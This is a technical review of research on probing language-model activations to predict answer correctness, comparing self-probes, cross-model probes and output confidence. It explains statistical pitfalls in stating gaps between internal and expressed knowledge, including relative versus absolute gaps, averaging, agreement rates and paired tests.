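A small text encoder stores few facts, so a probe could beat it by using general knowledge that any large model has. Comparing against another model of similar size is stricter. *Masked by Consensus*, by Tomer Ashuach and colleagues, makes this comparison for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K).

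For each question, the researchers recorded whether the target model answered correctly. Using these results as labels, they trained one probe on the target's own activations and others on the activations of other models. Every probe used activations from the question alone. If the target's own probe beat all the others, that would suggest that the target's activations contain information about its own success that the other models lack. The researchers call this privileged knowledge.

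On the full test sets, the self-probes had no such advantage for Llama or Qwen. Gemma's self-probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in seven of nine factual comparisons. Its lead therefore seems to come from its activations being more informative in general.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. They conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. However, Llama answers 78.3 per cent of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well as either model. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the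 two models know equally much about Llama's correctness.

When Xiao and colleagues also showed the models the finished answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on these questions and presumably knew more of the correct answers.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar advantage for strong reader models. Probes trained on one model detected invented names in text written by four others, and probes on larger models consistently did better. Such a probe has no access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, so it must be using the text itself or the reader model's knowledge.

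Two studies that did not use probes reached conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

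### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that their models agreed too often for a difference to show. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. If models A and B each answer half of a set of questions correctly and agree on 80 per cent, a score that records only whether B was right predicts A's correctness with an AUC of 0.80, although it uses no information from A.

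They therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which made up 14 to 30 per cent of each dataset. They kept the probes trained on all kinds of question rather than retraining them on this subset. Within the subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe retrained there on B's activations could predict A's success by learning to detect B's failures.

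The table shows the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best probe on another model. It includes a larger model, Qwen3 32B, which the researchers added as both a target and an outside source. The factual columns are averages over the three factual datasets.

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.019 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
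| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.003 | +0.023 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.009 |

On factual questions, every self-probe now leads on average, and the lead is statistically significant in nine of the twelve model-dataset combinations. The researchers report that self-probes close about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, a gain of roughly 0.02 in AUC.

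The self-probes also do poorly on these questions in absolute terms. The published differences and percentages imply that their AUC was about 0.49 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layers. The result therefore supports a small amount of privileged knowledge about facts, but a self-probe would be a poor guide to which model is right when two disagree.

The self-probes' advantage might come from the choice of questions. Models tend to disagree on questions where both are unsure, and self-probes might cope better with those. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. The mathematics results are stronger evidence against this explanation, because selecting disagreements in the same way gave self-probes no advantage on MATH.

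However, this selection puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. In their training data, signs that B would succeed usually meant that A would too, but on the selected questions those signs predict the wrong outcome. The gap on factual questions therefore reflects both what A's activations reveal about A and the harm from B's misleading signs. It still indicates that the activations contain something specific to each model, but its size doesn't measure the advantage on ordinary questions. An embedding model would be a fairer comparison on this subset because it only turns text into numbers, so it has no right or wrong answers of its own.

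The advantage for facts was near zero in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from fact retrieval. Much of the remaining signal came from names. When the researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of their margin over chance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probes fell to chance.

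### Predicting success and ranking answers

A probe that reads only the question gives every candidate answer to it the same score, so it can predict whether the model will succeed but can't rank the answers. Even a perfect self-probe of this kind would not show hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because their definition requires correct answers to score above incorrect ones.

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly from the model's uncertainty alone. A model whose training data did not include a person's name may be in a recognisably different state from one whose data did, and it will usually be wrong about that person's birthplace. A probe can detect this state without any information about where the person was born.

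*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates errors based on an association, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", from errors made without relevant knowledge. Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from using the tokens that name the subject and measured how much its output changed. If the change was at least as large as it typically was for correct answers, they counted the error as based on an association. Otherwise they counted it as made without relevant knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods distinguished errors without knowledge from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on an association.

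Llama made 7,381 errors without knowledge and 1,406 based on an association, so 84 per cent of its errors were the easily detected kind. The AUC for all errors is the average of the AUCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. With these proportions, a method that is no better than guessing when a strong association misleads the model would still have an overall AUC between 0.80 and 0.89.

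A subject's fame alone would predict much of this. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5 per cent of answers were correct and 94 per cent were errors made without knowledge of the answer, compared with 52 and 34 per cent among the most viewed.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured both abilities with a single probe. They sampled ten answers to each question from a reasoning model and read its hidden state after the reasoning, just before the final answer. The within-question AUC uses only questions that received both correct and incorrect answers. These are the results for Qwen3 14B:

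| Dataset | Probe, pooled | Probe, within questions | Answer frequency, within questions | Stated confidence, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| All four | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |

Answer frequency is the share of the ten samples that gave the same answer, so computing it requires no access to activations. It ranked the answers about as well as the probe, and for a second model, Ministral 3 8B, it scored higher (0.669 against 0.637). Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows the answer to, and they use the probe to train the model to state its confidence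 more accurately.

Their probe learned from answers to many different questions, so training rewarded it for telling easy questions from hard ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so a clue about the question could not separate the two. This may be partly why their probe kept a clear lead within questions. Goel and colleagues similarly controlled for difficulty by comparing the same arithmetic problem with and without a planted error.

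Even a probe that ranks answers may only be reproducing the model's own judgement of them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compared wrong answers that a model endorsed with correct answers that it rejected. A clean measure of correctness should score the correct answers higher, but directions in the activations fitted to correctness labels scored the wrong answers higher in 255 of 280 combinations of model, dataset transfer and layer. Asking the model to judge the answers would give much the same information as these directions.

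The evidence on whether probes beat the model's confidence is divided. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that simple measures of output confidence detected false answers better than probes in every model above 410 million. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions that a model had answered the same way eight times out of eight. The probe's AUC was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than that of the best single output score in all three model families, and its score still correlated with correctness after controlling for the confidence measures. But a probe that read the activations before the answer began had most of this advantage. Much of the signal therefore concerns the question and would not help to choose between two answers to it.

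### A text reader against a probe in looped models

Kirin compared a probe with a reader of the same text, both across questions and within them. The model solves logic puzzles by passing the text through the same layers four times. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. It reached an AUC of 0.758, while the probabilities of those tokens reached only 0.515.

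The text reader, a simple classifier that counted words and short letter sequences in the prompt and the same 48 tokens, scored 0.641. Kirin later found 15 answers in which the model had already stated its conclusion in a format that the filter had missed. With those answers removed, the probe scored 0.131 higher than the text reader, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.047 to 0.221.

The probe's lead fell to a third of its size when correct answers were compared with incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored 0.655 and the reader 0.611, a difference of 0.044 with an interval of −0.035 to 0.124. The interval includes zero, but also a lead nearly as large as the one across questions, so the test does not show that the probe and the reader perform equally well. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the reader scored higher on the same comparison, with 0.759 against the probe's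 0.709.

Kirin also used the second set to test difficulty. A baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the number of rules, scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, though the interval for that increase just includes zero (−0.006 to 0.109). One of the six facts was which option was correct, which Kirin included because the activations contained that information. Nobody would know the correct option for a new question, so this baseline is stronger than any that could be used in practice.

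Earlier versions of the study accidentally gave the baseline almost no influence. They compressed thousands of activations and a handful of surface features together into a few numbers, and the surface features kept about 0.01 per cent of the weight. The combined classifier was effectively the probe alone, so its lead over the baseline did not measure what the activations added. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the activations and adding the surface features afterwards.

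The comparison can also depend on a few labels. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model and a stronger baseline, scored 0.770 on the first set of puzzles, about the same as the probe. Kirin had labelled each answer by its last conclusion, and then relabelled it by its first. This changed 77 of 1,745 labels and left 29 incorrect answers in the test. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

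## Stating the size of a gap

Even after a fair comparison of a probe with a model's output, researchers can calculate the size of the gap in several ways. Depending on the method, the same two scores can produce a gap of 9 per cent or 68 per cent.

### Four formulas

Let I be the internal score, E the expressed score and c the chance level, on a measure whose best possible value is 1.

absolute gap = I − E

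relative gap = (I − E) / E

gap relative to the score above chance = (I − E) / (E − c)

share of remaining error removed = (I − E) / (1 − E)

In the yes-or-no experiment of Villuri and colleagues, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.964 and the model's logit margin had an AUC of 0.887, compared with the 0.5 that guessing gives.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.964 − 0.887 | 0.077 |
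| Relative gap | 0.077 / 0.887 | 9% |
| Gap relative to the score above chance | 0.077 / 0.387 | 20% |
| Share of remaining error removed | 0.077 / 0.113 | 68% |

All four results are correct. The last one is large because the margin already orders most pairs correctly. The margin puts 11.3 per cent of pairs in the wrong order and the probe puts 3.6 per cent in the wrong order, so the probe makes about two thirds fewer errors.

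The relative gap is hard to interpret for an AUC because it measures from 0, and an AUC of 0 means that a score ranks every pair backwards, not that it contains no information. Some researchers rescale AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking still gets 1. On that scale the two scores are 0.928 and 0.774, and the relative gap is 20 per cent instead of 9. The third formula gives 20 per cent on either scale because it already subtracts the chance level. The share of remaining error stays at 68 per cent, while the absolute gap doubles to 0.154.

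The three ratios become unstable when their denominators approach zero. Cho and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUC of 0.477 on TruthfulQA, against 0.929 for their classifier. Dividing the gap of 0.452 by P(True)'s score above chance, −0.023, gives about −1,965 per cent, even though the classifier scored much higher.

The share of remaining error removed has the same problem near the top of the scale. For Qwen3-4B, the probe led the margin by only 0.010, but the margin's AUC was 0.979, so the probe removed 48 per cent of the remaining error. By the same formula, the self-probes in *Masked by Consensus* had a lead twice as large but removed only about 5 per cent, because the probes on other models were close to chance on the questions where the models disagreed. The paper prints the difference in AUC beside each percentage, so readers can see how small the leads are.

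The choice of formula also affects how a trend looks. Between the 0.6-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the probe's absolute lead fell by about nine tenths, from 0.077 to 0.008, but the share of remaining error that it removed fell only from 68 to about 40 per cent. The probe seems nearly useless for the larger model if we look at the absolute gap, but under the error formula it still seems to correct two in five of the margin's ranking errors.

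### Which model has the larger gap

Gekhman and colleagues let their probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding:

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Probe's choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Gain in points | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Relative gain | 14.9% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Share of remaining error removed | 4.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
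| Share of reachable gain | 14.9% | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Llama gains more in points, but Mistral gains more in relative terms because it starts lower. The last row replaces the 1 in the error formula with the highest score the method could reach. The probe can't choose a correct answer that the model never sampled, so this ceiling is the score for a perfect choice among the samples, which would have been 44.2 per cent for Llama, 38.9 for Mistral and 49.8 for Gemma. Mistral is slightly ahead again when the gains are measured against these ceilings.

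Gemma gains least here despite having the largest relative gap in K, because the gain depends only on the probe's top choice and is measured against greedy decoding, not P(True).

The differences are larger in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, where a probe identified the culture of a mythological figure and the model had to write the figure's name. Three models have the same absolute gap:

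| Model | Probe | Free naming | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Share of remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 252% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 315% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 525% | 72% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 328% | 72% |

Among the first three models, Qwen has the largest relative gap and the smallest share of remaining error. Llama's gap is larger than Yi's in points but smaller in relative terms. The chance level for free naming is near zero, so subtracting it would barely change the relative gaps.

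A low expressed score also makes the relative gap imprecise. The study's 95 per cent intervals for the naming scores have a median half-width of 0.046. With an error of up to that size, Qwen's naming score could be between 0.074 and 0.166. Even if the probe's score were exact, the absolute gap would then be between 0.58 and 0.68, but the relative gap would be between about 350 and 910 per cent.

The share-of-error formula can give extreme values when the gap is negative. When Gemma 4 26B chose among ten names, it scored 0.96 and its probe scored 0.69. The formula gives −675 per cent because the model made so few errors. It makes more sense to swap the two scores and report that the model made 87 per cent fewer errors than the probe.

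### Comparisons that survive any formula

Saying that one model has a larger gap than another means comparing two differences, and the result can depend on the scale. The memory researcher Geoffrey Loftus pointed this out in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). A treatment may raise recall by more percentage points in one group than in another, but the researcher rarely knows whether equal steps in recall reflect equal steps in memory. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another, without changing the order of the scores, can make the difference between the two groups' gains vanish or reverse.

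All the formulas above agree on which model has the larger gap when one model's two scores both lie between the other's. Llama 3.1 8B names fewer mythological figures than Gemma 4 31B (0.25 against 0.43), but its probe scores higher (0.88 against 0.69), so Llama has the larger gap on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. Its relative gap is 252 per cent against Gemma's 60, and its share of remaining error is 84 per cent against 46.

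Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 1.5 9B have no such crossover, because Llama is higher on both scores. Whether Llama's gap is larger therefore depends on the formula. The same is true of the three models that share a gap of 0.63.

Whether a gap changes sign between models also does not depend on the scale. In the ten-option test, the probe scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B's own choices but lower than Gemma 4 31B's, and rescaling both scores in the same way cannot change which is higher.

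### Averages of percentages

Gekhman and colleagues report an average relative gain of 12.1 per cent for the three models in the answer-selection table. This is the mean of the models' gains of 14.9, 17.0 and 4.4 per cent. The relative gain calculated from the average accuracies, 21.2 per cent for greedy decoding and 23.7 per cent for the probe, is 11.8 per cent.

The two results differ because they weight the models differently. The percentage between the means is itself an average of the models' relative gaps, weighted by their expressed scores:

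percentage between means = sum of (E × relative gap) / sum of E

A mean of percentages counts every model equally, so a model with a low expressed score and a large relative gap, here Mistral, affects it more than it affects the percentage between the means. The two figures differ more when the researchers add the correct answer to the list if the model never sampled it. The mean of percentages is then 52.7%, and the percentage between the means is 50.9%.

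In the mythology study, the order of averaging matters far more. The mean of the 18 relative gaps is about 270 per cent, but the relative gap between the mean naming score and the mean probe score is about 205 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B raises the first average with a relative gap of 778 per cent, because it names only 9 figures in 100. If its unrounded naming score were 0.085 or 0.095 instead of 0.09, its relative gap would be about 830 or 730 per cent.

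Subtracting percentages causes a related confusion. Gekhman and colleagues describe adding the correct answer as a further 40 per cent gain compared with the probe. They get this figure by subtracting 12.1 from 52.7, but both of those percentages are relative to greedy decoding. Accuracy rises from 23.7 with the probe to 32.0 with the correct answer added, which is a 35 per cent gain relative to the probe. The further 40 per cent is also unrelated to the paper's better-known 40 per cent, which is the average relative gap in K.

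### What a 40 per cent gap in K leaves open

The abstract of Inside-Out gives the average gap in K only as a percentage, and the paper's bar chart marks each comparison with a percentage difference. Converting a percentage into points requires the expressed score that it refers to. Several pairs of K values would give a relative gap of exactly 40 per cent:

| Best expressed K | Probe's K | Absolute gap | Relative to score above chance | Share of remaining error |
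|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | undefined | 40% |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 440% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 240% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 173% | 74% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 140% | 93% |

The first and last rows are very different findings about a model: in the first, its output is no better than guessing and the probe is mediocre, while in the last, the output is fairly good and the probe is nearly perfect. The published average also combines several models and relations, so even the average K values would not reproduce it exactly, for the reason given above.

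How much a gap in K matters in practice also depends on where it falls on the scale. Gekhman and colleagues give a formula for the chance that the top-ranked answer in a sample is correct. When one answer in ten is correct, the formula gives K⁹. Raising K from 0.60 to 0.84 would then raise the chance from 1 to 21 per cent, while raising K from 0.70 to 0.98 would raise it from 4 to 83 per cent.

These figures are rough because the formula treats the nine comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same correct answer. As a result, it understates how often a weak score succeeds. A score that ranks ten answers at random has a K of 0.5, so the formula gives it a 1 in 512 chance of putting the correct answer first, when the true chance is 1 in 10. Even so, going from a good ranking to a nearly perfect one raises the chance of success by much more than the increase in K suggests.

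### Agreement and divergence

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a probe and a model answer the same questions correctly. If each is right on half the questions, they may be right on the same half or on opposite halves. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* therefore adds two measures that compare the probe with the model question by question.

The agreement rate is the share of questions on which both give their highest probability to the same option. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If p is the model's probability for an option and r is the probe's, then for one question:

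KL = sum over the options of p × log(p / r)

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The results for Qwen2.5 7B show that the measures can disagree about where the gap is large:

| Benchmark | Options | Probe's lead (points) | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4 | +21.3 | 61.8% | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | 4 | +2.5 | 60.3% | 0.86 |
| BBQ, age | 3 | +9.3 | 84.0% | 0.68 |
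| MMLU, science | 4 | +0.2 | 89.7% | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 0.0 | 98.5% | 0.55 |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the probe and the model choose different options on nearly two questions in five. On TruthfulQA, the probe is right in most of these cases. On GSM8K, the two are right almost equally often, and in the remaining cases both are wrong. The absolute gap in accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the two disagree, but frequent disagreement doesn't show that the probe is more accurate.

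This affects the study's own analysis. The researchers examined hidden states more closely on the three benchmarks with the lowest agreement, which include GSM8K. For Qwen, however, GSM8K ranks only sixth of eleven by the probe's lead in accuracy, while the BBQ questions about age rank second and were not among the three. The caption of the results table also wrongly describes a higher accuracy gain as a smaller gap. The gain is the probe's lead, so a higher value means a larger gap.

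Agreement also has a chance level, which rises with accuracy. If the probe and the model chose independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 33 per cent of questions on GSM8K, where their accuracies are 50.3 and 47.8 per cent. They would agree on about 83 per cent on ARC-Challenge, where both score 90.9 per cent. A raw agreement rate of 80 per cent would therefore be far above chance on GSM8K but slightly below it on ARC-Challenge.

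KL divergence also reflects differences in confidence. Suppose the model gives four options the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the probe gives them 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Both favor the same option, but the divergence is 0.77 with natural logarithms. This may be why the divergence stays at 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, where the model and the probe almost always choose the same option. Swapping the two in the formula changes the result in this example to 1.44, so a study has to state which direction it used.

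The divergence also depends on the number of options. If the model is certain and the probe spreads its probability evenly, the divergence is log 4 (1.39) with four options and log 3 (1.10) with three. The paper notes that the measure can compare only benchmarks with the same number of options. Even then, a high divergence may mean only that the model is more confident than the probe, and a calibration correction could remove that difference without changing any answer.

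### Intervals and significance tests

A gap also needs a measure of uncertainty. Both scores come from the same questions, so the test should be paired. An unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less than it would if each score came from a separate set of questions.

In Villuri and colleagues' results, the 95 per cent interval is 0.950 to 0.976 for the probe's AUC and 0.864 to 0.912 for the margin's. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give the interval for their difference a half-width of about 0.027, but the published interval, 0.057 to 0.096, has a half-width of about 0.020. The researchers obtained their intervals with a bootstrap, recalculating the results on 2,000 new samples drawn from the data with replacement. They sampled whole logical structures rather than single conclusions.

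Dividing the ends of that interval by the expressed score, held fixed, gives a rough interval of 6 to 11 per cent for the relative gap. Dividing them by the remaining error gives 50 to 85 per cent. Both intervals ignore the uncertainty in the denominator, so it is better to recalculate the whole ratio in every bootstrap sample. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the interval for the difference is 0.000 to 0.019. Its margin AUC is 0.980, so the probe could be removing almost none of the remaining error or almost all of it.

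For right-or-wrong answers, only the questions on which the two sides differ in correctness bear on the gap. McNemar's test compares the number that only the probe got right, a, with the number that only the model got right, b. When these counts are large enough, the test statistic is approximately:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

A z value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. Gemma's gain of 1.0 point in the answer-selection table amounts to about 17 of 1,735 questions. If only the probe was right on 27 questions and only greedy decoding was right on 10, z is 2.8. If the counts were 127 and 110, z would be 1.1, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

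Gekhman and colleagues used the same paired t-test for this table as for K, but with 200 groups of questions instead of 50. By this test, Gemma's 1.0-point gain is significant, and so is the 0.5-point gain from choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that a gain is large enough to be useful.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If a study ran twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real differences existed, it would have a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference. *Masked by Consensus* guards against this with the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction would matter less for the main results of *Inside-Out*,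 where all twelve differences were significant.

The tests in *Masked by Consensus* have a different weakness. They compare results across ten rounds of cross-validation, each of which trains on nine tenths of the data. Any two rounds share eight ninths of their training examples, so their results aren't fully independent, and a t-test that assumes they are can make a difference look more certain than it is.

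### Choosing a form

The absolute gap is the best default. It keeps its meaning when the expressed score is close to chance or to a perfect score. On an accuracy scale, a gap of 3 percentage points means 30 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, whatever the expressed score.

The relative gap is informative when zero means no success, as in free generation, and the expressed score is high enough to be a stable denominator. For AUC, K or multiple-choice accuracy, the gap is easier to interpret relative to how far the expressed score is above chance, provided that score is clearly above chance. The share of remaining error is most useful when both scores are high and each error has serious consequences. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may be false if some labels are wrong or if the right answer is missing from the list in answer selection.

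None of these forms can replace the raw scores. A reader can calculate all four from I, E and c, but can't recover any of the others from a percentage alone. For right-or-wrong answers, a study should also report how many questions only the probe got right and how many only the model got right, since these counts are enough for a paired test. A complete statement for Qwen3-0.6B is "probe AUC 0.964, margin AUC 0.887, chance 0.5, 1,200 conclusions from 30 structures, difference 0.076 before rounding (95 per cent interval 0.057 to 0.096)".
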